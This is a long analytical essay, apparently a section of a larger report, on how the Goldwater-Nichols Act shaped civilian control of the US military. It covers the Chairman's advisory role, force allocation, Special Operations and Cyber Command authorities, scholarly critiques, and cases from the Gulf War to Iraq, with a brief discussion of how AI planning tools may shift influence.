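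Some consolidation went ahead at lower levels. The Army merged several headquarters into a Western Hemisphere Command that serves both Northern and Southern Command, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army activates Western Hemisphere Command in historic transition ceremony*. In August 2026 Southern Command set up a joint task force for the hemisphere. *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere* (Peralta, 2026) describes it as a unified command for different parts of the military. Neither step removed a combatant commander. A Senate defense bill for fiscal 2027 would instead require six regional commands by law, including separate ones for Africa, Europe and the Middle East, according to the legislation-summary service PolicyRisk. If it passed, a future Chairman could not recommend merging them without asking Congress to change the law.

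So the Chairman's staff could bring a major concentration of authority to the Secretary's attention and largely decide what it was compared with, but they could not make the Secretary or the President act.

### Software that drafts plans and orders

The Pentagon already has software that does some of the same kinds of work as the Joint Staff. Every combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, an AI-powered command-and-control system, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it was adding data on supplies, budgets, and the readiness and location of forces. An adviser needs much the same data to recommend which command should get a carrier. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* also lists AI-enabled planning among Maven's functions.

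Nobody seems to have measured how such tools affect the Chairman's influence, so any answer is inference. One effect should be to weaken his control over drafting options. A Secretary who dislikes the Joint Staff's three options currently needs people with the time and expertise to write a fourth. With good software, a few civilians in his own office could write it in an afternoon, and so could a combatant commander. People outside the Joint Staff have such tools too. In September 2026, the Pentagon was giving three million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In March, the deputy secretary of defense had placed oversight of Maven entirely under Stanley's office, which is outside the Joint Staff. Researchers outside the government can also use these tools. For CSIS's *Using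 Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan*, researchers adapted a language model with more than 600 texts and used it to explore alternative command structures. That does not show whether the alternatives were any good, and outsiders lack the classified data that would make them useful.

Software could also strengthen the Joint Staff and the Chairman. Congress limited the Joint Staff by capping its headcount, which made sense when a staff's output depended on its size. If software lets 2,250 people do the work of 10,000, the cap no longer limits that output much. The rules that keep tours short would also have less effect, because a system that stores every plan and the reasoning behind it would preserve knowledge that is otherwise lost when officers leave. And if drafts become quick to produce, the Secretary will have far more of them than he can read, so someone will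 have to choose the two or three he sees. Section 153 already makes that largely the Chairman's job.

Software could also make it harder to tell advising from commanding. Suppose the Secretary approves a program that moves uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft between commands every hour, using priorities that the Joint Staff has set. The Secretary has formally given the order once, but an officer who later adjusts the priorities can take aircraft away from a combatant commander without anyone's signature. This power is hard to distinguish from the executive authority that section 155 forbids, unless the Secretary has to approve each change in the priorities.

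The Chairman would probably lose influence over a Secretary who wants to work without him and gain it over one who is content to rely on him. The first case deserves more attention than it gets. Section 163 permits the President to send orders through the Chairman but does not require it. A President or Secretary who leaves him out today loses most of the staff that knows how to write a workable order, including officers who may notice something wrong with it. If software could produce an equally workable order, they would lose much less by leaving him out, and fewer officers would read the order before it reached a combatant commander.

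## The services as suppliers of forces, and the commands that became exceptions

The 1986 Act left the services responsible for providing the ships, aircraft and troops that combatant commanders use to carry out their orders. The services run the recruiting offices and boot camps, buy the equipment, draw up the budgets and hold the boards that choose officers for promotion. The Pentagon calls an organization that prepares forces for someone else to command a "force provider."

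Section 165 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes each military department responsible for administering and supporting the forces it has assigned to combatant commands. A destroyer in the Persian Gulf therefore sails under Central Command's orders while the Navy pays its crew, supplies its spare parts and schedules its repairs.

This gives commanders and service chiefs different worries. The head of Central Command wants a ship this month, but the Chief of Naval Operations has to think about the fleet of the 2030s. A ship kept at sea too long this year may spend much of next year in a repair yard.

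### How a commander gets a force

The services keep some forces for training, readiness or their own functions, as War Room (2026), the online journal of the Army War College, explains. A commander who needs more than his assigned forces has to borrow them, and officials call the loan an allocation. The Joint Staff manages an annual plan of these loans, and the Secretary changes it by order when something unexpected comes up.

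Suppose the commander of Central Command wants a second destroyer for six months. He sends a request explaining what the ship is for. The Joint Staff checks whether the need is real and whether he could meet it with something he already has. It then asks the Navy, and any other command that might give up a destroyer, which ship could go and what would suffer. The Navy may answer that the only available ship is due for an overhaul. The Joint Staff writes a recommendation that accounts for such objections, and the Secretary decides. If he agrees, he signs an order naming the ship, the command that will receive it and the length of the loan.

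The Secretary signs an order every time forces move from one command to another, sometimes many times in a day, according to War on the Rocks' *Global Force Management Allocation Reform*. The article calls for more rigorous analysis behind these decisions and a law requiring congressional oversight of them. While Lloyd Austin was Secretary, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to him with the concern that commanders' extra requests had become so routine that they were stretching the forces too thin, Federal News Network reported. If they were right, the services' objections do not restrain commanders much, because a service can describe the damage that lending its forces will do but cannot refuse to lend them.

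When the destroyer arrives, it joins the command's naval component. The admiral in charge of that component answers to the combatant commander for operations and to the Navy for administration. The admiral sends the ship to a particular coast if the commander wants it there, but asks the Navy when the ship needs more sailors. These responsibilities can conflict, for example when the commander wants to keep a ship that the Navy wants to repair. The commander's powers under section 164 give him the advantage in the short run, but a serious dispute goes to the Secretary.

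### Whether the division is a check

This arrangement can be seen as a check on commanders. An officer who wanted to use his command for his own ends would have to do it with forces he did not design, and he would need help from several organizations that had little to gain by giving it. He could not quietly order weapons suited to his purpose, because a service would have to buy them and Congress would have to pay. He also could not easily fill his units with loyal followers, because most of his officers come from a service, expect to return to it, and look to it for their next promotion.

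Congress did not divide the work to make the services a counterweight to the commanders. None of the 1986 Act's eight purposes mentions this, and the reformers saw the services' hold over commanders as the problem they had to solve. The division can still restrain commanders even though nobody planned it that way. But an unplanned check is easy to give up, because nobody has the job of defending it when someone proposes a more efficient arrangement.

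The services also have no legal veto. A Chief of Naval Operations who thought a commander was about to misuse a destroyer could warn the Secretary or the President, but could not recall the ship, because only the Secretary can remove an assigned force from a command.

The services' leverage over commanders works slowly. Over several years, the Navy can leave a weapon out of its budget, send a command weaker crews, or pass over the officers whom a commander favors. But a destroyer at sea already carries its missiles and enough fuel and food to operate for some time, so nothing in the Navy's budget would stop a commander from misusing it over the next three days. In a long campaign, the commander would have to go back to the services for more munitions and fresh crews. The division between services and commands therefore offers some protection against a commander who slowly builds up a private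 force, but very little against one who suddenly misuses the force he has.

Separating the services from the commands offers even less protection against the President or the Secretary, who have authority over both. A Secretary who wanted a particular force for a bad purpose could order one set of officers to build it and another to use it. The services could stall, as they did after 1958, but they would have no legal right to do so.

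Automation would weaken some of this leverage and might strengthen the rest. An uncrewed boat has no crew for the Navy to promote or pass over, but its commander still needs spare parts, software updates and replacement boats. Whoever supplies these may matter more to the commander than the Navy's promotion boards do now. Control of equipment and budgets is therefore important, and Congress has already moved part of it from the services to two combatant commands.

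### Special Operations Command

In October 1986, within three weeks of the Goldwater-Nichols Act, Congress made the first exception when it ordered the creation of a Special Operations Command. Special operations forces, such as the Navy SEALs and the Army's Green Berets, carry out raids, train foreign fighters and do other work for which ordinary units are not suited. Senators Sam Nunn and William Cohen, who led the effort in the Senate, believed the services neglected these units in favor of tanks, carriers and fighter aircraft. The failure at Desert One was a large part of their case.

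The notes to section 167 of the U.S. Code, *Unified combatant command for special operations forces*, show that the command's powers grew in stages. The 1986 text let the commander develop and acquire equipment "peculiar" to special operations, meaning equipment the services do not need for their ordinary units. In 1987 Congress gave him an agency head's purchasing powers, which the civilian secretaries of the military departments also have. In 1988 it added the power to prepare budget proposals for special operations forces and to control spending on them. Congress seems to have realized that permission to buy equipment is of little use to a commander if a service decides how much money he gets.

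The AC-130J gunship shows how the services and Special Operations Command divide the work. The Air Force buys a C-130 transport aircraft, and the command adds its own navigation and weapon systems, according to *Special Operations Forces* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The command therefore depends on the services for the aircraft but controls the systems that make it a gunship.

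Section 167 gave the commander only some of a service's powers. He monitors the promotions of special operations forces, but the military departments still run the promotion system. Unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise, the regional commander commands a special operation, and the principal function of Special Operations Command is to prepare forces. In most operations, then, one officer still supplies the force and another uses it, but Special Operations Command has taken over part of the supplier's role from the services.

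As an exception to this rule, the President or the Secretary can direct the head of Special Operations Command to run a selected mission himself. He would then be using a force that he had trained and equipped and whose budget he had written. Only his civilian superiors, and no service, could keep him from getting the equipment his plans required.

Special operations forces grew from about 45,700 people in 2001 to 73,900 in 2023, according to GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2024). U.S. Special Operations Command's annual funding rose from about $2.4 billion to $14 billion, more than tripling after inflation. The command still has only about 3 percent of the Pentagon's forces and under 2 percent of its budget, and its small size brings lighter oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Special Operations Command Acquisition Authorities* (2018), most of its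 purchases fall into the lowest cost category, which requires less oversight and lets officials lower in the command approve them. Some observers say this makes the command quicker and more willing to take risks.

### The assistant secretary

A four-star officer holds the power to buy equipment in Special Operations Command, whereas a civilian secretary holds it in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Congress had partly anticipated the problem of civilian oversight in 1986, when it created an Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict to oversee the command. For thirty years, however, the assistant secretary mostly coordinated with the command on administrative matters and reviewed its budget papers.

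In December 2016 Congress placed the assistant secretary between the Secretary of Defense and the commander in an administrative chain of command. This chain covers matters peculiar to special operations, such as their readiness, organization, money and equipment. Operational orders still go straight from the Secretary to the commander. The law's negotiators described the new role as "service secretary-like." Like the Secretary of the Navy, the assistant secretary was to oversee how forces are built without directing them in battle.

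The likeness is weakest in buying equipment. The assistant secretary has no acquisition authority and does not direct the command's acquisition executive, the official who supervises its purchases. Part of the difficulty is the wording of section 167. The 2016 amendment placed the commander's work on budgets, training and requirements under the assistant secretary's "authority, direction, and control," but Congress did not add that phrase to the paragraph on acquisition. Since the administrative chain expressly includes equipment, there is some support in the text both for the view that the assistant secretary has authority over acquisition and for the view that he does not.

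Putting the reform into practice took years. When GAO (2019) examined it, 28 of the 31 unfinished actions had no clear time frame. Under Pentagon guidance, the assistant secretary still reported to the under secretary for policy on administrative matters, although the law had him report directly to the Secretary. Congress had also written into law a council through which the assistant secretary could bring the parties together, but it did not meet for more than five years, until May 2022. Officials in his office blamed the lack of Senate-confirmed leaders, and a senior official at the command blamed a shortage of staff.

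The assistant secretary's place in the Pentagon also kept changing. In November 2020 an acting Secretary of Defense moved him out of the policy office. Six months later the next Secretary moved him back, but let him keep reporting directly to the Secretary on administrative matters.

The assistant secretary's office made progress in these years. It began to review and approve the command's budget. In December 2020 the assistant secretary took over responsibility from the commander for the command's special access programs, which are secret programs with unusually strict limits on who may know about them. Officials in his office told GAO that the commander's control of these programs had made outside oversight difficult. By January 2023 the office reported that it had completed 49 of the 57 steps it had set itself. A senior official at the command also saw a significant benefit in the assistant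 secretary's presence at the Pentagon's senior meetings, because they produced useful feedback.

But the office remained small. It grew from 22 full-time staff in October 2018 to 56 in September 2023, when it estimated that it needed between 80 and 94. The assistant secretary told Congress in March 2023 that he needed more senior posts so that his office could send people of the right rank to meetings. Rank mattered because his staff were trying to oversee generals and admirals who outranked them.

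The 2026 audit examined purchases more closely and found that the assistant secretary "cannot effectively" oversee the command's acquisition programs. In February 2025, his officials asked to attend a briefing on a program he had marked for special attention, and the command's acquisition executive refused. The command said that it had split its monthly reviews in two and kept the second half for its own people, and that the assistant secretary's staff had received the same information as before. That November, the command held a two-day meeting with contractor officials about problems with Armed Overwatch, an aircraft program also marked for special attention. The assistant secretary's officials learned of the meeting only afterward; the command said the discussions were sensitive.

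The assistant secretary's officials could look up programs in the command's online portal, but some of its data were out of date. Two people in the Pentagon were assigned to monitor the command's acquisitions, and they actively followed only eleven of more than eighty programs. As of January 2026, there was no plan to add staff. Thirteen people had held the assistant secretary's post since 2017, so most of them probably had too little time to learn which questions to ask.

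None of this shows that the command wasted money or that its commander defied anyone. GAO examined nine of the costlier programs, and the command reported that eight were meeting their cost goals. Five were late, by seven months to almost five years. One of them, an uncrewed underwater vehicle, was two years and five months behind schedule. Such delays are common in military purchasing, and blaming them on weak oversight would be hard to justify.

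The audits show how much the overseers depend on the people they oversee. A service secretary can ask his own acquisition executive for a document and discipline him if he does not provide it, but the assistant secretary has to ask an executive who works for the commander. He can appeal to the Secretary of Defense, but only about problems he knows of. Congress ordered the Pentagon to settle the terms of his access to meetings and information by December 2025, nine years after it created his new role. The Pentagon missed that date, and in January 2026 it began a review, due to end in June, to agree on how the oversight should work. In February it also gave the assistant secretary a second deputy, whose duties include overseeing the command's resources.

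### Cyber Command

According to the Congressional Research Service, Cyber Command defends the military's computer networks, supports other commanders with cyber operations and defends the country against cyberattacks. Congress largely modeled it on Special Operations Command. Section 167b, which dates from the same 2016 law as the assistant secretary's new role, repeats much of section 167 almost word for word. Congress had already given the commander the power to buy equipment peculiar to cyber operations.

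Later laws gave the commander of Cyber Command more control over money. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, in December 2021 Congress made the commander responsible for the budget to train, equip, operate and sustain the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that the services supply for cyber operations. He gained control over spending in January 2022 and over the whole budget process from fiscal 2024. The law excluded military pay and the facilities support that the services provide. In December 2022 Congress ordered the creation of an office inside the command to manage its main collection of cyber weapons, sensors and software. The military departments must hand over those programs by December 2027.

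| | Special Operations Command | Cyber Command |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Buys what is peculiar to special operations | Buys what is peculiar to cyber operations |
| Budget | Proposes and controls spending on special operations forces | Proposes and controls spending on the Cyber Mission Force, except military pay and some facilities |
| Promotions | The services run them; the commander monitors | The services run them; the commander monitors |
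| Command of missions | Normally the regional commander | No default in favor of the regional commander |
| Civilian overseer | Assistant secretary for special operations | Principal Cyber Advisor |

Cyber Command and Special Operations Command differ in their missions. In 2016 Congress described Cyber Command's principal function as preparing forces, as it had for Special Operations Command. But in 2017 it deleted a subsection on who commands cyber missions, and in 2021 it changed the command's purpose to "direct, synchronize, and coordinate" cyber planning and operations. Cyber Command therefore uses much of the force whose equipment and budget it controls. When Congress ordered a study of the arrangement in 2022, Cyber Command's commander also headed the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence. The division between supplying and using forces is probably weaker at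 Cyber Command than at any other combatant command.

There seem to be good practical reasons for letting one headquarters handle both jobs, though they do not remove the risk. Cyber tools go out of date quickly, and the people who use them are often the first to know what they need next. A cyber operation may also pass through computers in several regions at once, so a rule giving it to the regional commander would often be hard to apply.

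The Principal Cyber Advisor, a civilian who advises the Secretary of Defense, oversees these powers. His authority covers the command's administration and support, including its readiness, organization and equipment, but the U.S. Code expressly excludes operations. Congress also had the under secretaries responsible for acquisition and for research oversee the new office that manages cyber programs. Their staffs and expertise ought to help. But the Principal Cyber Advisor could easily have the same problem as the assistant secretary, since he too must oversee a four-star officer whose headquarters holds most of the information.

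The services still have the most influence over Cyber Command through the people they supply. For the 2022 study, Congress asked how to correct "chronic shortages of proficient personnel" in key jobs, and whether one service, or an entirely new one, should supply the cyber force. It also asked for a plan to fix shortfalls in the force's readiness, and suggested looking at how Special Operations Command and the services worked together on personnel. A year later it told the Pentagon to ensure that people were fully trained before joining a Cyber Command unit and owed enough years of service to justify the cost of their training.

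There is reason to doubt that the services' control over personnel works well as a check. For years it held back Cyber Command's ordinary, lawful work without anyone in the services having to object to a particular mission. It would hold back an improper mission just as indiscriminately, if the mission needed people the command lacked. A command that bought its own machines and needed few recruits would largely escape this constraint. The Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in September 2026, might be such a command.

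## Whether the 1986 Act weakened civilian control

The dispute is about how much influence officers have over decisions that civilians are supposed to make. Few people on either side fear a coup. Critics of the Act think it gave the Chairman too much power, while its defenders think it gave the Secretary of Defense a useful ally and that most of the trouble since then has other causes.

### The charge against the Chairman

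In *Unintended Consequences of the Goldwater-Nichols Act* (1998), Christopher Bourne argued that Congress had raised the Chairman almost to the level of the Secretary. Bourne was a major in the Marine Corps, which had opposed the Act, but his argument does not depend on loyalty to his service.

Bourne began with Goldwater, who opened the Senate's hearings in July 1983 by asking whether the country could still afford the "207-year-old concept" that civilians are supreme in military matters, and who blamed civilian interference for defeat in Korea and Vietnam. Bourne thought Goldwater had a real grievance. The laws of 1949 to 1958 had concentrated power in the office of the Secretary of Defense, and Robert McNamara used it to shut out the chiefs, who met the President only twice in 1965 before the decision to send ground troops to Vietnam. In Bourne's view, Congress then repeated the mistake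 by giving one officer the power to exclude everybody else.

Bourne thought the Act could weaken civilian control without any disobedience. A service chief may still submit a dissent, but Bourne estimated that a chief could do so perhaps once or twice in his tenure and remain effective. Ferdinand Eberstadt, who studied defense organization in the late 1940s, held that a split among the chiefs normally meant that military expertise could not settle the question, so a civilian should. If the Chairman presents a single recommendation and no chief dissents, the Secretary may never learn that such a question existed.

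The Chairman also has a better staff than the Secretary. Les Aspin, who championed the Act as chairman of the House Armed Services Committee and later served as Secretary of Defense, said in 1994 that it had greatly improved the officers on the Pentagon's military side. He added that the civilian side had declined because ethics rules about officials' later employment discouraged good candidates. In bureaucratic decisions, he said, "the side capable of making the best arguments will normally prevail." In 1995 a government commission found that political appointees in the Secretary's office often lacked experience in strategy, operations and budgeting.

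Bourne's last point concerned budgets. Before 1986, officers mostly planned what the forces would do, and the civilian heads of the military departments proposed what to buy. The Act required the Chairman to judge whether the departments' budgets fit the strategic plans and to offer alternatives. Bourne found it odd that an officer should check the work of service secretaries who nominally outrank him. He also thought Congress had lost influence, because it had long worked through the service secretaries and chiefs, who now decided less.

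Much of this is persuasive, but Bourne went too far when he called the Chairman the "de facto commander of the Armed Forces." His own examples from the 1991 Gulf War show how much freedom the Secretary still had. He noted that a civilian assistant to the Secretary first conceived the maneuver that enveloped Iraq's Republican Guard, and that the Air Force's own staff in Washington drew up the air plan. Bourne concluded that the war went well because leaders ignored the structure Congress had created, but nothing in the Act stopped a Secretary from taking a good idea from a civilian or a service staff.

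### Kohn's wider complaint

In *Out of Control*, written a year into Clinton's presidency, the historian Richard Kohn described a broader decline in relations between officers and civilians and collected signs of open contempt. An admiral had to get to the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* before Clinton to make sure the crew received the President properly. The Air Force retired a two-star general for publicly disparaging Clinton. Officers at the Army's staff college jeered a congressman who lectured them on the powers of Congress.

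Bad manners are weak evidence of lost control. Kohn offered better evidence in a later essay, *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (2002). He wrote that officers had become able to impose their own view on many policies, though he saw no crisis or conspiracy. In 1993, for example, Aspin tried to drop the requirement that American forces be able to fight two regional wars almost at once, but he gave in after critics charged that the change would embolden adversaries. Kohn thought the administration so feared a quarrel with the military that each service chief and regional commander, and sometimes even a division commander, could veto a major change in force structure.

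Kohn's evidence supports critics of the Act only in part. He traced the problem to the late 1940s, when the military grew too large for the civilians who oversaw it, and he thought Republican administrations had weakened civilian control again after McNamara. A veto shared among so many officers also seems unlikely to have resulted from a law that concentrated advice in the Chairman and took power from the service chiefs.

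General Colin Powell, Chairman from 1989 to 1993, rejected the whole diagnosis. In *An Exchange on Civil-Military Relations* (1994), by Kohn, Powell and colleagues, he wrote that things were "not out of control" and complained that Kohn had assigned him major responsibility for a "non-crisis." Hooker, in *Soldiers of the State*, later called the academic criticism "largely inaccurate and badly overwrought," though he acknowledged tension in the relationship. Powell was defending his own record, but Kohn was writing about influence, and people can disagree about how much influence is too much even when they agree on every incident.

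### Commanders as diplomats

Another complaint was that the regional commanders had become diplomats with more resources than the ambassadors in their regions, as the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest argued around the turn of the century. A regional commander deals with dozens of countries rather than one, and he has a large staff, his own aircraft, and training and exercises to offer. Locher defended the Act but shared some of this concern. He pointed out in 2001 that only the Defense Department had officials in the field with responsibility for a whole region, and he thought it might become unacceptable in the long run for military officers to represent American security interests so powerfully.

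The subject came up again in November 2015, when Senator John McCain held a hearing on whether to revise the Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *30 Years of Goldwater-Nichols Reform* (2016) records the testimony. Jim Thomas, a former Pentagon planner, called the regional commanders "super Ambassadors" and said diplomacy took time they needed for war planning. In Iraq and Afghanistan, he said, they made only "cameo appearances" before the Pentagon set up new headquarters to run the fighting. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, also described the commanders' shift toward diplomacy, but he welcomed it. He wanted to cut their warfighting staffs and keep the diplomacy because he thought officials in Washington were too absorbed in daily politics to build lasting relationships abroad.

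Priest's complaint is about civilian control only in a loose sense. The commanders took influence mostly from the State Department, and the Secretary of Defense could still tell a commander to cancel a trip. The Act was also only a small cause of this shift. It raised the commanders' standing, but they could outspend ambassadors because Congress funded the armed forces far more generously than diplomacy. Still, a President who hears about a country mainly from a general may come to think of its problems as military ones.

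### The defense, and its concessions

Locher, who had directed the Senate's staff study, graded the Act in 2001 against nine objectives, counting better operations and better management separately. He gave it a B-minus for civilian authority, the Act's first purpose. It got an A each for military advice, the commanders' responsibilities, their authority and the effectiveness of operations. Strategy and contingency planning got a C, the management of joint officers a C-plus, and the use of resources and the running of the department a D each.

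Locher, who helped write the Act, gives it a modest grade on civilian control. His case for that grade begins with the Secretary's legal position, which nobody now disputes. The report that accompanied the Act declared that the Secretary has "sole and ultimate power" in the department on any matter on which he chooses to act. Before 1986 the services had often lined up against him. By 2001, according to Locher, the usual dispute set the Secretary and the Chairman against the services, so it was no longer a contest between civilians and officers. Dick Cheney, who was Secretary during the Gulf War, called the new military advice a significant improvement on the "lowest common denominator" of earlier years.

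But Locher conceded Bourne's main premise, that the Joint Staff had become much more capable than the Secretary's civilian staff. The drafters had hoped the two would be equally capable. Locher attributed the gap only partly to better officers. He said the Secretary's office was also performing worse, and that Secretaries seemed reluctant to use all their authority. Bourne and Locher agree that the civilian side was too weak but disagree about how much the Act was to blame.

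At the 2015 hearing Locher again listed weak civilian leadership among the Pentagon's main problems. As a small example, he cited the Secretary's policy office, which in the late 1990s began routinely rotating all its staff among different subjects, so even its most experienced people might know little about the issues they managed. Meanwhile, officers fresh from the field kept arriving at the Joint Staff. The Act did not require the policy office to rotate its staff.

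Thomas was harsher, testifying that the Act had "inadvertently undermined civilian control" by making the Chairman principal adviser to both the President and the Secretary. The Chairman thus had two bosses, and officers on the Joint Staff saw themselves mainly as serving an adviser to the President. The Secretary was supposed to oversee the combatant commanders' war plans but had no military advisers of his own to challenge them, and the Joint Staff was reluctant to offer second opinions.

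Thomas proposed strengthening the Chairman by putting him in the chain of command, with authority over the combatant commanders on the Secretary's behalf, and replacing the Joint Staff with a true general staff. He argued that the Chairman could not settle disputes between commanders and had to "cajole and persuade." Locher likewise complained that the Joint Staff fell back on consensus when it faced a stark choice. This testimony counts against Bourne's prediction. Seventeen years after he warned that the Chairman could turn civilians into figureheads, experienced insiders were worried that the Chairman could not get decisions made.

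Whether the Act weakened civilian control depends heavily on which civilians are meant, as a more recent review shows. *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years* (Wills 2024), published by the Center for Maritime Strategy, reassessed Locher's nine objectives without giving letter grades. Steven Wills thought that command of operations had arguably improved, but that the Act had not enabled the country to win in Iraq or Afghanistan. He doubted that anyone could say whether military advice was better, since it is hard to tell bad advice from unwelcome advice. He argued that the Constitution gives civilian control to Congress, where it was never in doubt, and that the reformers had merely promoted Pentagon bureaucrats. He wanted far fewer of these bureaucrats and a smaller structure led by officers who would answer directly to Congress.

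This remedy is nearly the opposite of Locher's, and it has a serious problem. Congress can cut a budget or hold a hearing, but it cannot supervise a military operation from day to day. With a smaller civilian staff, the Secretary would depend even more on the Joint Staff to tell him what was going on.

### Handy's comparison of before and after

Most of these writers argued from experience or a few examples. Kristina Handy tried to be more systematic in her doctoral dissertation, *Civilian Control, Good Advice and Service Management* (2005). She compared decisions before and after 1986 in three areas: budgets and weapons, military operations, and the integration of Black, female and gay troops. She used government documents, memoirs and histories to trace what the participants wanted and which of them got it.

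For each area, she asked whether civilians prevailed when they and the military wanted different things, whether they got candid advice that was not distorted by loyalty to one service, and whether they could manage the services' rivalries. One idea she was testing was the political scientist Christopher Gibson's claim that the Act had weakened civilian control by making the services more harmonious. Gibson argued that rivalry had helped civilians control the military, because services that disagreed would tell them things that a united military would not.

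Her findings depended on the area:

| Area | Civilian control | Military advice | Management of the services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets and weapons | Weaker, or mixed | Mixed | Mixed to better |
| Operations | Mixed to better | Mixed to better | Better |
| Integration of troops | No clear effect | Mixed or unclear | No clear effect |

Handy concluded that the Act had "at worst" no net effect on civilian control. Handy found little support for Gibson's fear in operations, where the clearest change was that the services lost influence. The evidence was stronger on budgets, where a council of senior officers, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, took over from civilians in the Secretary's office some of the work of reconciling the services' programs. Bourne had singled out this area, in which Handy found some loss of civilian control.

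Handy's definition of control is clear enough to test, but it leaves out the kind of influence that worried Bourne most. She counted civilians as in control if they prevailed when differences were "manifest." If the Chairman leaves an option out of a briefing, there may be no manifest difference, and the Secretary will get what he thinks he wants. For the same reason, her observation that civilian leaders had not complained of losing control is not very reassuring. Handy also acknowledged that nobody has established how much civilian control is right. Reformers thought civilians had too little before 1986, and their opponents thought the Act would leave them with less.

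### Powell as Chairman

Powell was the first Chairman to serve his whole term under the Act, and critics of the law usually have him in mind. After the Cold War he recommended cutting the armed forces by a quarter, a plan known as the Base Force. The Act probably helped him, because a Chairman who needed every service chief's agreement could hardly have proposed cuts to all the services. Some scholars think the military had too much influence over the size of the cuts. However, President George H. W. Bush and Cheney could have rejected the plan, and they adopted it.

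During the Gulf War, Powell and General Norman Schwarzkopf, the head of Central Command, were the main military advisers to the civilian leaders. Accounts differ on whether Powell filtered Schwarzkopf's advice before it reached the White House. The Act's effect on the services is clearer. The Commandant of the Marine Corps, General Al Gray, tried to change how Schwarzkopf would use the Marines and appealed to both Schwarzkopf and Cheney. He failed, and Handy thinks he would most likely have succeeded before 1986. The Act had strengthened the commander relative to a service chief, as Congress intended, but not relative to Cheney.

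Bourne and Handy interpreted one episode of the Gulf War in opposite ways. When Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel, Schwarzkopf was reluctant to spare forces against them, though the attacks might have drawn Israel into the war. Bourne wrote that Powell, the Chairman, stepped in and sent Patriot missile batteries, and he saw this as an adviser acting as a commander. Handy saw it as the moment when Cheney took firm control of a military led by the most powerful Chairman in the country's history. Both can be right if Powell acted on Cheney's authority. In that case, Cheney overruled Schwarzkopf with Powell's help, which is roughly what the six former Secretaries who endorsed reform in 1985 had hoped for.

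Under Clinton, Powell seemed to have much more power, although the statute had not changed. Clinton had promised to let gay people serve openly. When he met the chiefs in January 1993, there were six officers and six civilians in the room, and his aide George Stephanopoulos later wrote that the President "did not hold the balance of power." Clinton accepted the compromise called "Don't Ask, Don't Tell." Yet the chiefs were united on this question, so the old committee would have given him the same advice. Congress also backed them. The House had passed a resolution against Clinton's policy, and Sam Nunn threatened to hold up a family-leave bill that Clinton wanted. Clinton lost to a coalition that included elected civilians as well as officers.

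In September 1993 the American commander in Somalia, Major General Thomas Montgomery, asked for tanks, other armored vehicles, artillery and gunships. Central Command cut most of the list. Powell endorsed what remained, Aspin refused it, and Powell did not argue. Ten days later Somali fighters shot down American helicopters in Mogadishu and fought the soldiers who went to the crash sites. It is uncertain whether the tanks would have arrived in time. Aspin, the civilian, had prevailed by Handy's definition, but she found no clear evidence that Clinton understood the danger his troops were in. Aspin and Powell were on poor terms, and neither had a legal duty to take the matter to the President. The Act sped up advice by sending it through fewer people, but this also meant that one bad relationship could do more harm.

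### Kosovo

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. General Wesley Clark commanded the campaign as both head of the American European Command and NATO's supreme commander. He was leading a war in his own region and had direct access to allied governments, so if the Act had made combatant commanders too powerful for civilians to control, his case should have shown it.

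Clark lost most of his arguments with Washington. He wanted to prepare for a ground invasion, but Clinton had said in public that he did not intend to send troops to fight, and the Pentagon resisted. Clark asked for Apache attack helicopters, which went to Albania and never saw combat. Secretary William Cohen and the Chairman, General Hugh Shelton, came to distrust Clark, in part because he had so many other people to talk to. That summer they arranged for him to leave his post early.

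This was effective control in a narrow sense, but it hurt the conduct of the war. According to Kohn, Clinton was "virtually divorced from his theater commander," and misunderstanding and distrust spoiled Clark's dealings with Cohen and Shelton. Kohn thought the result was a badly conceived campaign that lasted longer than almost anyone involved had expected. A short chain of command helps little if the people in it avoid talking to each other. The Joint Chiefs also had doubts, and senior officers let reporters know that they had not heard a compelling argument that the national interest required a war, but Clinton still went to war.

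Clark also met resistance from his subordinates. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, wanted to concentrate on targets in and around Belgrade, while Clark kept pressing for attacks on Serbian forces in Kosovo. Short objected strenuously but carried out the orders. The sharpest resistance came after the bombing ended, when Clark told Lieutenant General Michael Jackson, the British commander of the NATO force entering Kosovo, to block the runway at the Pristina airfield, which Russian troops had occupied. Jackson refused because he thought it might start a war with Russia, and neither London nor Washington backed Clark.

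Jackson could refuse more safely than Short because he had a government of his own to appeal to. His refusal shows that a commander's power over his subordinates can depend on who else they answer to, but it is not evidence about the strength of the American chain of command.

### Planning the invasion of Iraq

The planning for Iraq is the strongest evidence that the short chain of command can work in favor of civilians. In late 2001 President George W. Bush asked his Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, to review the plan for a war with Iraq. The plan called for several hundred thousand troops, and Rumsfeld thought it slow and out of date. Through 2002 he went over successive versions with General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, and pressed for a smaller, faster force. He also went through the deployment orders himself and approved them in batches instead of following the schedule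 the military had prepared.

The service chiefs had little part in this, and Franks did not want them in his planning. The Chairman, General Richard Myers, advised but showed no sign of the dominance Bourne had predicted for his office. Under the system David Jones had described in 1982, in which every service had a veto, the Army's leaders would have had a much better chance of delaying a plan they thought too small.

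At a congressional hearing in February 2003, a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many soldiers it would take to occupy Iraq. Shinseki answered that it would take on the order of several hundred thousand. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly called such estimates "wildly off the mark." The invasion began the next month with a much smaller force than an earlier plan had called for. That force took Baghdad in three weeks, but many people later blamed the disorder that followed on a lack of troops.

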